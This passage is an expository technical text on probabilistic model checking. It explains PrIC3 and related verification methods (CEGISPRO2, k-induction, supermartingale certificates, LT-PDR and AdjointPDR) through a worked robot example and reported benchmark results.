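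Suppose the robot always drives fast and λ is 0.11. The steps from start to passage and from passage to crash give start a lower bound of 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, which is too low to refute the claim. When the solver also finds the step from passage back to start, this one step accounts for all the round trips and raises the lower bound to the exact value of 0.125, which refutes the claim.

The algorithm stops as soon as either bound settles the question. Otherwise, it continues until it has found every step between danger states. The remaining steps then lead to states that cannot reach a bad state, so the calculation gives the exact probability.

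The running time depends mainly on the number of danger states. Polgreen and colleagues tested pIC3 on models of several dice and answered questions about one with 10.6 billion states, for which PRISM ran out of memory. When there were many bad states, pIC3 was much slower than PRISM on the models PRISM could handle, so pIC3 is most suitable for rare events.

### Frames that contain probabilities

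PrIC3 works on MDPs, and each of its frames assigns every state a value between 0 and 1. In frame i, a state's value must be at least the maximal probability of reaching a bad state from there within i steps.

IC3 usually searches backwards from a bad state through its predecessors. PrIC3 instead searches forwards from the initial state, because the Bellman operator Φ computes the value of a state from its successors.

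Batz and colleagues require the frames to satisfy four invariants:

- **Initiality:** F₀ is 1 for bad states and 0 for all others.
- **Chain property:** Fᵢ ≤ Fᵢ₊₁, so no state's value falls from one frame to the next.
- **Frame-safety:** the value of the initial state is at most λ in every frame.
- **Relative inductivity:** Φ(Fᵢ) ≤ Fᵢ₊₁, so recomputing the values of one frame gives nothing higher than the values of the next.

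F₀ contains the exact probabilities of reaching a bad state within zero steps. If Fᵢ is an upper bound for i steps, then Φ(Fᵢ) is an upper bound for i + 1 steps, and so is Fᵢ₊₁, because it is at least as high as Φ(Fᵢ). Every frame is therefore an upper bound for its own number of steps. This alone doesn't prove safety, because frame-safety for F₁₀ only shows that the risk within ten steps is at most λ, and the risk within eleven steps could still exceed λ.

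Two equal consecutive frames remove this limit. If F₁ = F₂, for example, relative inductivity gives Φ(F₁) ≤ F₂ = F₁, so F₁ is an inductive bound and holds for any number of steps. By frame-safety, F₁ is at most λ at the initial state, so the model is safe.

### The queue of obligations

Each round of PrIC3 begins with a new frame in which every state has the value 1. This frame satisfies all the invariants except frame-safety, which requires the initial state's value to be at most λ. PrIC3 therefore queues an obligation to lower the initial state's value in the new frame to λ. An obligation consists of a frame i, a state s and a number δ, and requires the value of s in frame i to be at most δ.

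PrIC3 works through the queue like this:

1. Take an obligation that concerns the lowest-numbered frame. If that is frame 0, or if the obligation demands a value below 1 for a bad state, stop and return "false".
2. For each action in s, compute the average value of its successors in frame i − 1. If no average exceeds δ, lower the value of s to δ in frames 1 to i, wherever it is higher. This resolves the obligation.
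3. If the average for some action exceeds δ, choose a value for each of its successors so that the average would be at most δ. Add an obligation for each successor in frame i − 1, and put the original obligation back in the queue.

In step 2, one check is enough for all the frames involved, because the chain property ensures that values in earlier frames are no higher, so the averages there cannot exceed δ either. PrIC3 takes the lowest-numbered frame first, so it handles a state's successors before returning to the state itself. Bradley uses the same order in IC3, where a different order could create duplicate obligations and keep the algorithm from finishing.

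When the queue is empty, all four invariants hold again. PrIC3 then adds the next frame and starts propagation. It copies each state's value from one frame to the next only if relative inductivity still holds. Propagation can make two frames equal without any further obligations.

The queue can contain several obligations for the same state and frame. If one requires at most 0.3 for passage and another at most 0.25, resolving the second also resolves the first, so PrIC3 discards the first. Ordinary IC3 doesn't need this rule because it either removes a state or leaves it in.

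### Why PrIC3 has to guess

The choice of values in step 3 is the main difficulty in extending IC3 to probabilities. Suppose start must have a value of at most 0.15. For "fast", the values of passage and done have to satisfy

0.5 · passage + 0.5 · done ≤ 0.15.

One solution is 0.3 for passage and 0 for done. Others are 0.2 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.3, with infinitely many in between. With λ = 0, both values must be 0, which leaves nothing to choose, and PrIC3 behaves almost exactly like IC3.

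All these splits satisfy the immediate requirement, but some assign states values below their true probabilities, and no later step can justify those values. Batz and colleagues point out that finding a good split is about as hard as solving the whole problem. PrIC3 therefore guesses the values heuristically, using an oracle that gives a rough estimate of each state's risk.

### The robot at λ = 0.15

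F₀ is 1 for crash and 0 for the other three states. F₁ starts as 1 everywhere. The first obligation is to lower the value of start to 0.15 in F₁. Both "fast" and "slow" have an average of 0 in F₀, because the robot cannot crash within one step of start, so PrIC3 resolves the obligation immediately. It then adds F₂, also 1 everywhere, and finds nothing to propagate.

In the second round, start has to come down to 0.15 in F₂. The average for "fast" in F₁ is 1, because passage and done both still have the value 1. Suppose the heuristic chooses 0.3 for passage and 0 for done. PrIC3 then has two new obligations in F₁:

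- Passage must be at most 0.3. Its recomputed value from F₀ is 0.2, the probability of crashing in the next step, so PrIC3 lowers passage to 0.3.
- Done must be at most 0. It leads only to itself and has the value 0 in F₀, so PrIC3 lowers it to 0.

PrIC3 now returns to start. The average is 0.15 for "fast" and 0.03 for "slow", so PrIC3 can lower the bound for start to 0.15 in F₂, which empties the queue.

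Propagation comes next. The recomputed value of passage from F₁ is 0.4 · 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.26, which is at most 0.3, so PrIC3 copies 0.3 into F₂. It also copies the 0 for done. F₁ and F₂ are now equal:

| Stage | Frame | Start | Passage | Done | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | F₁ | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2, queue empty | F₁ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2, queue empty | F₂ | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
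| Round 2, after propagation | F₁ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2, after propagation | F₂ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The model is safe for λ = 0.15. PrIC3 has found the same bound that was the first example of an inductive bound, without computing the true maximum probability of 0.125.

With good guesses, the method also works at λ = 0.125, where interval iteration never finishes. The obligation for start leads to obligations with bounds of 0.25 for passage and 0 for done. The recomputed value of passage is exactly 0.25, and the frames become equal in the second round, as before.

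The "wait" action, which kept the upper bound of interval iteration at 1, isn't a problem here either. The average for "wait" is the value of start in the previous frame, which is 0 in the first round and 0.15 in the second. Neither exceeds 0.15, so the run is the same as without "wait", and PrIC3 doesn't have to collapse the end component.

A looser threshold can still save work. Batz and colleagues give a chain of six states where the true probability of reaching a bad state is 5/9. Proving that exact threshold takes five rounds, and proving 0.9 takes four.

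### What "safe" and "false" mean

When PrIC3 reports that a model is safe, the result holds even if the guesses were poor. A guess only creates an obligation, and PrIC3 lowers a value only after checking it against the previous frame.

The search through the queue always ends if the guessing rule is adequate, meaning that the values it chooses for an action's successors bring that action's average down to δ or below. A rule that repeated the current values, 1 for passage and 1 for done, would not be adequate, and the obligation for start would keep returning to the queue. With an adequate rule, an obligation returns at most once for each action available in its state. Any new obligations that an obligation creates are for the frame below, so there can be only finitely many.

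The number of rounds is also finite. If the model is unsafe, the risk exceeds λ within some number of steps n. To be a true bound, frame n would have to give the initial state a value above λ, but frame-safety requires a value of at most λ. No frame can meet both requirements, so PrIC3 must return "false" by round n. For example, the robot's maximal risk within four steps is 0.12, so no valid F₄ exists when λ = 0.11.

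On safe models, IC3 finishes because a finite system has only finitely many sets of states, so the frames have to repeat eventually. PrIC3's frames are lists of probabilities, which can keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts without repeating. To prevent an endless search, PrIC3 also returns "false" if two successive rounds deal with the same set of states and still produce no equal frames.

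"False" therefore means only that the model may be unsafe. Suppose that at λ = 0.15 the heuristic assigns 0.2 to passage and 0.1 to done. The second round succeeds because the probability of crashing within one step of passage is 0.2. But the crash accounts for the whole 0.2, so when passage has to meet the same limit over more steps, start must have the value 0. Two rounds later, PrIC3 requires the risk within two steps of start to be 0, but the actual risk is 0.1, so it returns "false" even though the model is safe.

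PrIC3 again returns "false" at λ = 0.11, where the model is unsafe. It also returns the subsystem of states that appeared in the queue, and a separate check must determine whether that subsystem is a refutation or the guesses need to improve.

### Lowering many states at once

So far, each obligation has lowered the value of one state. A model with billions of states needs something closer to IC3's generalization, which removes whole groups of states. Generalizing is harder in PrIC3 because it has to guess both which states to include and a suitable value for each.

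PrIC3 describes states by variables, such as a position or a counter, and stores each frame as a set of formulas that limit the values. It checks these formulas with an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but can also handle arithmetic. For a proposed group of states, PrIC3 uses the solver to check whether any state in the group has a recomputed value above the proposed limit. If none does, PrIC3 lowers the bound for the whole group at once. Otherwise, the solver returns a state that violates the limit. PrIC3 can therefore analyze a model without listing its states.

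PrIC3 forms a group of states by dropping one variable, as IC3 does. The group contains all states that agree with the original one on every other variable, and the limit becomes a formula in the dropped variable. Batz and colleagues tried four kinds of formula, which they describe for Markov chains.

A simple chain, similar to one of the paper's test models, shows how these differ. A robot has to make 50 moves, and each has a 1% chance of ending in a crash. With m moves left, its probability of crashing is 1 − 0.99^m, which is about 0.395 at the start.

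A constant limit is useless here because if every position had the value v, recomputing would give 0.01 + 0.99v, which is higher than v unless v is 1. Batz and colleagues also found constants unhelpful in practice.

A linear formula can do better, and PrIC3 fits one through two points. The first comes from the obligation, here λ at 50 moves left. The second is the recomputed value of the state at the far end of the range where the same transition rule applies, here 0.01 at one move left. For λ = 0.5, the line is 0.01 · m. This bound is inductive, so one short formula covers all 50 moves. But no linear formula over the whole chain can prove a threshold below 0.5, because the true risk follows a curve.

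Polynomials can follow the curve more closely. PrIC3 again starts with a line. Whenever the solver returns a state that violates the limit, PrIC3 adds that state and its recomputed value as another point and fits a polynomial of higher degree. It stops when the solver finds no more violations. But the polynomials become part of the frame, and those of high degree make all later queries much slower.

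The fourth kind, which Batz and colleagues call hybrid, replaces the polynomial with a piecewise-linear formula that is still a sound limit. In the example, two linear pieces of 25 moves each are enough to prove a threshold of 0.4375, and five pieces of ten moves each are enough to prove 0.41. Each further piece brings the provable threshold closer to 0.395 but adds another case for the solver to handle.

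## PrIC3: oracles, the refutation check and the measured results

The core of PrIC3 can return "false" either because the model is unsafe or because the guesses were poor. Batz and colleagues put the core inside an outer loop to find out which. A conventional solver checks the subsystem that the core returned. If this check doesn't show that the model is unsafe, the loop improves the guesses and runs the core again.

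### The outer loop

The loop starts from the oracle that guides the guesses:

1. Build an oracle by some cheap method.
2. Run the core with guesses derived from the oracle. If the core reports that the model is safe, stop with that verdict.
3. Otherwise, compute the maximal reachability probability in the returned subsystem. If it exceeds λ, stop and report that the model is unsafe.
4. If it doesn't, add the subsystem's states to the set of states examined so far and improve the oracle's estimates for that set. Then go back to step 2.
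5. Once the set includes every state of the model, the improved oracle is exact. Compare its value for the initial state with λ instead of running the core again.

A poor oracle can slow the loop but can't cause a wrong verdict. The core's "safe" verdicts hold whatever the oracle's guesses were, and the loop reports "unsafe" only after the solver has confirmed it.

### From estimates to guesses

When an obligation at one state requires lower values for its successors, PrIC3 has to choose a value for each one. The oracle's estimates can be too high to use directly. For example, if the oracle's estimates are 0.5 for passage and 0 for done, the average for "fast" is 0.25. An obligation of 0.15 at start needs a lower average, so it would keep returning to the queue.

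Batz and colleagues therefore use only the ratios between the estimates. Suppose an obligation requires state s to have a value of at most δ, and action a violates it. For each successor t, let Ω(t) be the oracle's estimate and x(t) the guess. PrIC3 chooses the guesses that minimise

Σ | x(t) / Σx − Ω(t) / ΣΩ |

subject to

Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t) = δ,

where a bad successor counts as 1 in the second formula. The first formula keeps each successor's share of the total close to its share in the oracle, and the second makes the average exactly δ.

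For the state start with δ = 0.15, the guesses for passage and done must add up to 0.3. The estimates 0.5 and 0 lead to the guesses 0.3 and 0, as do the exact probabilities, 0.25 and 0. The earlier run proved this threshold with the same guesses. An oracle that overestimates all risks by the same factor therefore leads to the same guesses as an exact one.

An average below δ would also be sound. Batz and colleagues chose equality because it leaves more room between the limits and the true probabilities. In the example, passage only has to stay below 0.3, although its true value is 0.25.

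The threshold determines how accurate the oracle's ratios have to be. At λ = 0.15, an oracle that rates passage at least 9.5 times as high as done is enough to prove safety in the second round. Passage then gets a limit of at least 0.2714 and done gets a limit of at most 0.0286, and these values form an inductive bound. At λ = 0.125, the only inductive bound gives done the value 0, so the oracle has to rate done as completely safe.

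### What an unsafe subsystem proves

The subsystem consists of the states that appeared in the queue of obligations, with all their actions. It omits transitions to other states, so an action's transition probabilities can add up to less than 1. The missing probability counts as never reaching a bad state.

Any run that reaches a bad state inside the subsystem is also a run of the whole model, with the same probability. If a policy reaches bad states with probability above λ in the subsystem, it also does so in the whole model, whatever actions it takes elsewhere, because runs that leave the subsystem can only add to the risk. So if the subsystem is unsafe, the whole model is too. Batz and colleagues state this correctly as a lemma, but the sentence before it says by mistake that the original model is "also safe".

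The whole model can be unsafe even if a subsystem is safe. For example, the subsystem with only start and crash has a crash probability of 0, because it leaves out the passage, the only place where the robot can crash.

This check can use any conventional method, such as linear programming. Even plain value iteration could confirm a refutation, apart from rounding errors, because its values are lower bounds. If it stopped too early, it might miss a refutation, and the loop would refine unnecessarily.

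### A false alarm at λ = 0.15

Suppose the oracle assigns 0.5 to both passage and done. The first round of the core succeeds as before. In the second round, start must have a value of at most 0.15 in F₂. The rule divides the total of 0.3 equally, so passage and done must each have a value of at most 0.15 in F₁.

This is impossible for passage, because the robot crashes on its next step from there with probability 0.2, whatever happens afterwards. PrIC3 tries to lower the values of passage's successors in F₀, but F₀ is fixed, so the core returns "false".

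By then, all four states have appeared in the queue. The solver computes a maximal crash probability of 0.125, which is below 0.15, so the alarm was false. Because the subsystem includes the whole model, the loop goes straight to its last step and reports that the model is safe. In this small example, PrIC3 solves the whole problem by conventional means.

### A refutation at λ = 0.11

With the same oracle and λ = 0.11, passage and done must each be at most 0.11. The core again returns "false" in the second round, but this time the solver confirms that the model is unsafe.

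The states start, passage and crash are enough for the refutation. No path to a crash goes through the state done, so without it the maximal probability of a crash is still 0.125, which exceeds 0.11.

An exact oracle leads to the same refutation, but more slowly. It sets the limits at 0.22 for passage and 0 for done, and the second round succeeds because the risk within one step of passage is only 0.2. In the third round, keeping passage at 0.22 requires the value of start in F₁ to be at most 0.05, which is still possible.

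In the fourth round, PrIC3 needs the same limit of 0.05 for start in F₂. The value of passage in F₁ would then have to be at most 0.1, which is below its direct crash probability of 0.2, so the core returns "false". It had to fail by this round, because the probability of crashing within four steps from start is 0.12. Bad guesses can therefore help when a model is unsafe, because the subsystem reaches the solver sooner.

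### Improving the oracle

After a false alarm, PrIC3 solves a linear program over the states examined so far and replaces the oracle's estimates for those states with the results. For transitions to any other state, the linear program uses the oracle's old estimate.

Suppose the set contained only start, passage and crash, and the oracle still rated done at 0.5. The linear program would give 0.5625 for start and 0.625 for passage. Both estimates are much too high, but passage now has a higher estimate than done. At λ = 0.15, the new guesses would be about 0.167 for passage and 0.133 for done. The guess for passage would still be below 0.2, so the core would fail again. Once the set includes done, the estimate for done falls to 0 and the other estimates become exact.

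The set has to grow with every refinement, so if a new subsystem adds no states, PrIC3 also adds the successors of the states already in the set. The number of refinements therefore can't exceed the number of states, but in the worst case PrIC3 solves the entire model after a series of failed attempts. With λ = 0 and all guesses set to 0, PrIC3 never needs a refinement, because whenever the core fails, the returned subsystem contains a path to a bad state.

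To avoid refinements, the prototype corrects some guesses while the core is still running. It records how each obligation arose, and if the obligations start to form a cycle, it first changes the guesses involved. After a refinement, it starts again with new frames. Batz and colleagues tried reusing the old frames, but this made the program slower because the values in those frames didn't fit the new guesses.

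### Four kinds of oracle

Batz and colleagues tried four ways of building the first oracle:

- **Exact values.** A solver computes the true probabilities. This makes PrIC3 pointless in practice, since the value for the initial state already answers the question, but it shows how the core behaves with perfect information.
- **Simulation.** The program simulates runs, records the states they visit and uses relative frequencies as estimates.
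- **A few value iterations.** The program applies the Bellman operator a limited number of times, 100 in the experiments. Risk spreads backwards from the bad states, so the estimates are most useful near them.
- **Partial exploration.** The program explores up to 5,000 states, starting with those closest to the initial state, and solves a linear program in which every unexplored state counts as bad. The estimates are most useful near the initial state.

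For the robot, simulation works well after very few runs. A run that ends in done never crashes, so done gets the estimate 0, while a single crash gives passage a positive estimate. Two value iterations also give done 0 and passage 0.2. Partial exploration does worse if it has explored only start, because it then counts both passage and done as bad. The resulting oracle gives them the same estimate, which causes the false alarm at λ = 0.15.

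The exact oracle sometimes did worse than the rough ones. On a model of Zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices choose their own network addresses, with about 10,000 states, PrIC3 with the exact oracle ran out of time or memory at every threshold tested. With the simulation oracle and polynomial generalization, it took at most 0.3 seconds. On a chain of about 1,000 states with λ = 0.4, PrIC3 with polynomial generalization took 22 seconds with the exact oracle and one second with either the simulation or the value iteration oracle. At λ = 0.9, however, the exact oracle was the fastest of the three.

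Batz and colleagues don't explain this. One plausible cause is that computing the exact values can be slow. Kori and colleagues found that Storm's exact engine took 262 seconds on a Zeroconf model of this size. Another is that accurate guesses can delay a refutation, as in the robot example.

Neither cause explains the result on the chain, which is safe at λ = 0.4 and which Storm's exact engine solved in 0.014 seconds. The size of the numbers may have slowed the SMT solver there, though this is untested. If each of 1,000 moves has a 1/2000 risk of a crash, the exact probability of crashing is a fraction whose denominator has more than 3,000 digits.

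Another result suggests that accuracy isn't the problem. Partial exploration can cover every state of a model with at most 5,000 states, so its estimates should also be exact there. Yet on a "double chain" of about 1,000 states with λ = 0.3, PrIC3 without generalization finished in 588 seconds with partial exploration but reached the 15-minute limit with the exact oracle. With 100 value iterations, it took 193 seconds.

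### The measured results

Batz and colleagues wrote the prototype in Python using the SMT solver Z3. They ran it on one core of an Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 with 8 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit, and compared it with two engines of Storm 1.4. The main experiments used the partial-exploration oracle.

The models came from four families. Zeroconf and BRP, a protocol that resends lost packets a limited number of times, are standard test cases. The other two are the chain, in which each step either moves a counter forward or leads to a bad state, and the double chain, which adds a second mode with a different risk.

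The table shows a selection of the results, in seconds. "Failed" means that both Storm engines ran out of time or memory.

| Model | States | True probability | λ | PrIC3, no generalization | PrIC3, best variant | Storm, best engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRP | 10³ | 0.035 | 0.1 | timeout | timeout | < 0.1 |
| BRP | 10³ | 0.035 | 0.01 | 51.3 | 51.3 | < 0.1 |
| Zeroconf | 10⁴ | 0.5 | 0.52 | timeout | 0.2 | < 0.1 |
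| Zeroconf | 10⁹ | about 0.55 | 0.75 | timeout | 3.4 | failed |
| Zeroconf | 10⁹ | about 0.55 | 0.52 | timeout | timeout | failed |
| Zeroconf | 10⁹ | about 0.55 | 0.45 | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | failed |
| Chain | 10³ | 0.394 | 0.35 | 91.8 | 91.8 | < 0.1 |
| Chain | 10⁴ | 0.394 | 0.3 | timeout | timeout | < 0.1 |
| Chain | 10¹² | 0.394 | 0.4 | timeout | 6.0 | failed |
| Double chain | 10³ | 0.215 | 0.3 | 588.4 | 0.5 | < 0.1 |
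| Double chain | 10⁷ | 0.00026 | 0.00027 | timeout | 281.2 | failed |

PrIC3's most impressive result is on the chain with 10¹² states, where it proved in six seconds that the risk is at most 0.4. The true value is 0.394. As in the 50-move example, one formula in the counter can cover all the states, so the size of the model matters little.

Without such formulas, PrIC3 didn't prove safety for any model with more than about 1,000 states. No type of generalization was always best. PrIC3 was slower with linear formulas than without generalization. On the small double chain with λ = 0.3, hybrid generalization took half a second, compared with 138 seconds for polynomial generalization. But at λ = 0.216, close to the true probability, hybrid generalization ran out of memory, and PrIC3 was fastest without generalization, at 597 seconds.

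A looser threshold usually helped, but not always. For the largest double chain, the prototype proved the bound λ = 0.00027 but timed out on λ = 0.004, about 15 times the true probability. It also failed to prove the small BRP model safe at λ = 0.1, nearly three times the true probability, although Storm solved that model in under a tenth of a second.

### Refutations were harder

Refuting λ = 0.45 for the Zeroconf model was easy despite the model's 10⁹ states, because the solver only had to check a subsystem of one state. Moves from that state directly to a bad one were enough to exceed the threshold. At λ = 0.52, which is also below the true probability, every variant timed out.

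Apart from such one-state cases, PrIC3 refuted a threshold only on models with about 1,000 states. Even there, refutation took large subsystems, with 431 states for the chain at λ = 0.35 and 324 for BRP at λ = 0.01. In these models, the risk is spread over long sequences of steps, so a small subsystem accounts for only a small part of the probability.

The conventional solver's refutation checks also took much of the running time. On the chain at λ = 0.35, the single check took 82% of the running time. On BRP at λ = 0.01, the loop needed 43 checks, which took 45% of the running time without generalization. Storm could have solved either model completely in a fraction of that time.

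Proofs of safety needed far fewer refinements by the outer loop. In the comparison of oracles on small models, PrIC3 needed at most one refinement whenever it proved safety. Refuting λ = 0.15 for the small double chain, however, took 25 refinements and 374 seconds with the simulation oracle. With the other three oracles, PrIC3 did not refute it within the time limit.

### An independent rerun

Kori and colleagues later reran the prototype with the same time limit on a different machine with 16 GB of memory. The general pattern held, but individual times changed so much that small differences in the original table mean little. The small chain at λ = 0.4 took 272 seconds without generalization, up from 20, and the small double chain at λ = 0.3 took two seconds with polynomials, down from 138.

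The evaluation also includes two families of models that don't suit PrIC3. On a grid with about 1,000 states and a Haddad–Monmege chain of similar size, every PrIC3 variant ran out of time or memory. Storm solved the grid in about 0.01 seconds.

Kori and colleagues report that the prototype did not run for MDPs, and they list all four of the original model families as Markov chains. The theory of PrIC3 covers MDPs, but these measurements only show how it performs once a policy has fixed every choice. They don't measure its speed when it has to bound the risk under every policy, including those of an agent still learning.

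### Searching for a whole formula at once

PrIC3 guesses values for states one at a time and generalizes later. In *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead start with a formula for the entire model and search for suitable coefficients, without an oracle. Their tool, CEGISPRO2, works on Markov chains written as short programs.

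Their example is a version of BRP that sends eight million packets. Each attempt fails with probability 0.001, and the transmission fails after ten failed attempts in a row. The model has about 80 million states, but two variables describe them all: the number of packets sent and the number of consecutive failures. While the transmission is running, the bound has the form

α · sent + β · fail + γ.

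CEGISPRO2 first sets all three coefficients to 0, and an SMT solver checks whether the resulting bound is inductive. It isn't, because with one packet left to send and nine consecutive failures, the next attempt causes the transmission to fail with probability 0.001, but the bound is 0. This state produces the linear constraint 0.001 ≤ α · 7,999,999 + β · 9 + γ, which the next coefficients must satisfy.

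After six such constraints, the tool finds an inductive bound that proves λ = 0.9. No formula of this form can prove λ = 0.8, although the true probability is below 0.8. CEGISPRO2 then divides the states into regions and gives each region its own linear formula. This process always ends for a finite model, because every state can eventually have its own region.

For a finite model, a failed search here proves that no formula of the chosen form works, which is more precise than what "false" means in PrIC3. But the method assumes that the claim is true and searches only for a proof, so it doesn't refute an unsafe model. Proving a lower bound on a probability requires a separate procedure with additional conditions.

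The tool had two hours and 8 GB of memory for each task. On a chain with 10¹² states, where Storm failed, it proved three increasingly tight thresholds in 1, 24 and 4,933 seconds. Its bound had three linear pieces for the loosest threshold and 23 for the tightest. On a grid with a million states, it found no bound within the time limit, even for the loosest threshold, while Storm took 11 seconds. Batz, Chen and colleagues leave open whether better formulas would help or whether the grid has no simple piecewise linear bound.

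Another way to get more from a simple formula is to make the check less strict. *Piecewise Analysis of Probabilistic Programs via k-Induction* (2024) uses k-induction, which recomputes the values several times before comparing them with the proposed bound. For k = 2, the steps are as follows:

1. Recompute every value from the proposed bound F.
2. For each state, keep the lower of the old and new values.
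3. Recompute again. If no result exceeds F, then F is a true upper bound.

This works because the list from step 2 is inductive and lies at or below F. For example, the values 0.15 for start and 0.4 for passage failed the ordinary check earlier. Recomputing them gives 0.2 and 0.26, so the lower values are 0.15 for start and 0.26 for passage. Recomputing from these gives 0.13 and 0.26. Neither exceeds the original value for its state, so the original values pass.

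On most of its 13 test programs, the k-induction method found a single linear upper bound that ordinary induction could not prove. It looks for tight bounds and doesn't need a threshold, whereas CEGISPRO2 stops once it has proved the threshold it was given. In a direct comparison on only two simple programs, both methods took less than a second and k-induction gave tighter bounds.

### Estimates from reinforcement learning

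Batz and colleagues describe the simulation oracle as a naive simplification of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of actions from experience. Many learning agents already compute a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a function can also serve as a proof if the reward is chosen suitably.

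For example, suppose a robot that always drives fast gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in done or crash, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The final states then have value 10, start has value 8.27 and passage 8.38. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0 for the final states, 1.73 for start and 1.62 for passage. The expected difference after the next step is 0.81 from start and 0.69 from passage, so the difference falls by at least 0.9 on average at each step until the run ends. Because it can't become negative, the run ends with probability 1.

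The proof doesn't depend on how the agent obtained the numbers. Like PrIC3's guesses, they must pass a separate check before they are accepted. However, the proof only shows that something happens with probability 1. It gives no upper bound on the probability of a crash, so it can't show whether that probability exceeds a threshold such as λ = 0.15.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and confirmed the results with PRISM. They computed the values by solving equations, so the experiments don't show whether a trained agent's approximate values would pass the check.

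The check also needs the transition probabilities. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify that an agent reaches its goal with probability 1 in a general unknown MDP. However many transitions an agent has observed, it may have missed a rare one that leads to a trap. If the agent knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, it can learn a certificate, based on the expected time to reach the goal, that others can check.

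## AdjointPDR: refuting a threshold with linear inequalities

PrIC3 searches only for a proof of safety. If that search fails, a conventional solver must determine whether the model is unsafe, and this rarely worked on larger models. In *The Lattice-Theoretic Essence of Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, Kori, Urabe and colleagues (2022) developed a version that searches for a proof and a refutation together. They called it LT-PDR, after lattice theory and property directed reachability, the other name for IC3. A year later, two of them and several other researchers improved the search for refutations with AdjointPDR.

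### The two theorems behind the search

Lattice theory studies ordered collections. For an MDP, the collection consists of lists that give each state a value, and one list is at or below another if its value is at or below the other's in every state. For a system without probabilities, the collection consists of sets of states, ordered by inclusion. The same theory therefore covers both IC3 and its probabilistic variants.

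The Knaster–Tarski theorem implies that the least fixed point of the Bellman operator Φ is the smallest inductive bound. A model is therefore safe exactly when some inductive bound gives the initial state a value of at most λ.

Kleene's theorem shows that applying Φ repeatedly, starting from 0 everywhere, converges to the same fixed point from below, as in value iteration. If the maximal reachability probability exceeds λ, the value of the initial state must therefore exceed λ after finitely many applications. For the robot, five applications are enough to refute λ = 0.11. The theorem requires Φ to be continuous, which it is for any finite MDP.

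### How LT-PDR combines them

LT-PDR builds two sequences of lists. The proof sequence consists of frames much like PrIC3's, and two equal neighbouring frames give an inductive bound. The refutation sequence runs backwards from a list that violates the threshold. Each earlier list must be high enough for Φ to produce the next one, and the refutation is complete when the sequence reaches a list that is 0 everywhere.

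For the robot with λ = 0.11, the backward sequence can develop like this:

1. Start must have a value just above 0.11.
2. Under "fast", this follows if passage is just above 0.22.
3. Passage gets 0.2 from its direct route to crash, so start only has to be just above 0.05.
4. This follows if passage is just above 0.1.
5. The direct route to crash is enough for that, so only crash needs a value, which is 1.
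6. Φ gives crash the value 1 even when every state starts at 0, so the refutation is complete.

The second step involves a guess, since LT-PDR could also have given the state done a value just above 0.22 and the state passage a value of 0. That sequence could never get back to 0, because done leads only to itself and no other state could supply its value.

The frames help to detect such dead ends. Once a frame limits done to 0, no useful refutation can give done a higher value at that point. A failed refutation attempt also identifies values that the frames should exclude, so LT-PDR lowers the frames to exclude them. PrIC3's obligations resemble the lists in the backward sequence, but PrIC3 uses them only to search for a proof. A completed sequence in LT-PDR is itself a refutation, so it needs no separate check by a solver.

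Kori and colleagues tested whether this exchange helps on systems without probabilities. Searching only for a proof timed out after ten minutes on one safe system, and searching only for a refutation timed out after ten minutes on one unsafe system. LT-PDR solved the first in 1.5 seconds and the second in 0.3 milliseconds. On another unsafe system, however, searching only for a refutation took 3 microseconds, while LT-PDR took 1.6 seconds.

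### Keeping every acceptable list

In a system without probabilities, the guess is unnecessary because each backward step has a single best answer. Given a set of safe states, this step produces all states whose successors all lie in that set. Mathematicians call this operation the adjoint of the forward one, which takes a set of states to all their successors.

For the robot, a single answer would have to be the highest list for which Φ gives start a value of at most 0.11, but no such list exists. Under "fast", a list with 0.22 for passage and 0 for done meets this bound, and so does a list with 0 for passage and 0.22 for done. Any list at or above both has at least 0.22 for each of the two states, so Φ gives start at least 0.22, which is above the bound.

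AdjointPDR solves this by keeping the whole set of acceptable lists. (The version for MDPs is called AdjointPDR↓ in the paper.) The algorithm starts with all lists that respect the threshold. Each backward step produces the set of lists that Φ maps into the previous set. This set is always unique, so the algorithm doesn't have to choose how to divide a limit between passage and done.

Kori and colleagues proved that AdjointPDR can imitate any run of LT-PDR. The reverse doesn't hold, because one sequence of sets can represent many of LT-PDR's refutation attempts at once.

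### The backward steps on the robot

Let λ be 0.11 and let the robot always drive fast. The first set contains every list in which start is at most 0.11. To take a step back, replace each state in the inequality with the average of its successors:

| Backward steps | Condition on the values |
|---|---|
| 0 | start ≤ 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 · passage + 0.5 · done ≤ 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.2 · start + 0.7 · done + 0.1 · crash ≤ 0.11 |
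| 3 | 0.1 · passage + 0.8 · done ≤ 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.04 · start + 0.84 · done + 0.02 · crash ≤ 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.02 · passage + 0.86 · done ≤ −0.01 |

In the third step, crash disappears because Φ always gives it the value 1. Its contribution of 0.1 moves to the right-hand side, which falls from 0.11 to 0.01. The fifth step subtracts another 0.02, which makes the right-hand side negative. No value can be negative, so no list satisfies the last inequality. The set is therefore empty, which refutes λ = 0.11.

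The coefficients are probabilities. For example, after two steps the robot is at start with probability 0.2, done with probability 0.7 and crashed with probability 0.1. The last right-hand side is 0.11 − 0.12, where 0.12 is the probability of crashing within four steps.

An empty set refutes the threshold because it excludes even the list with 0 everywhere. Applying Φ five times to that list, with the robot driving fast, therefore gives start a value above 0.11. By Kleene's theorem, the maximal reachability probability is at least this value.

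If the program records which action it used at each step, the refutation amounts to a policy and a number of steps. Anyone can check it by following that policy for that many steps and adding up the probability of a crash. The policy's choice of action may depend on the step number, but the threshold applies to such policies too.

### One action per state

The table ignores "slow", although Φ takes the maximum over both actions. To keep the exact set, the first backward step would need a second inequality:

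0.1 · passage + 0.9 · done ≤ 0.11.

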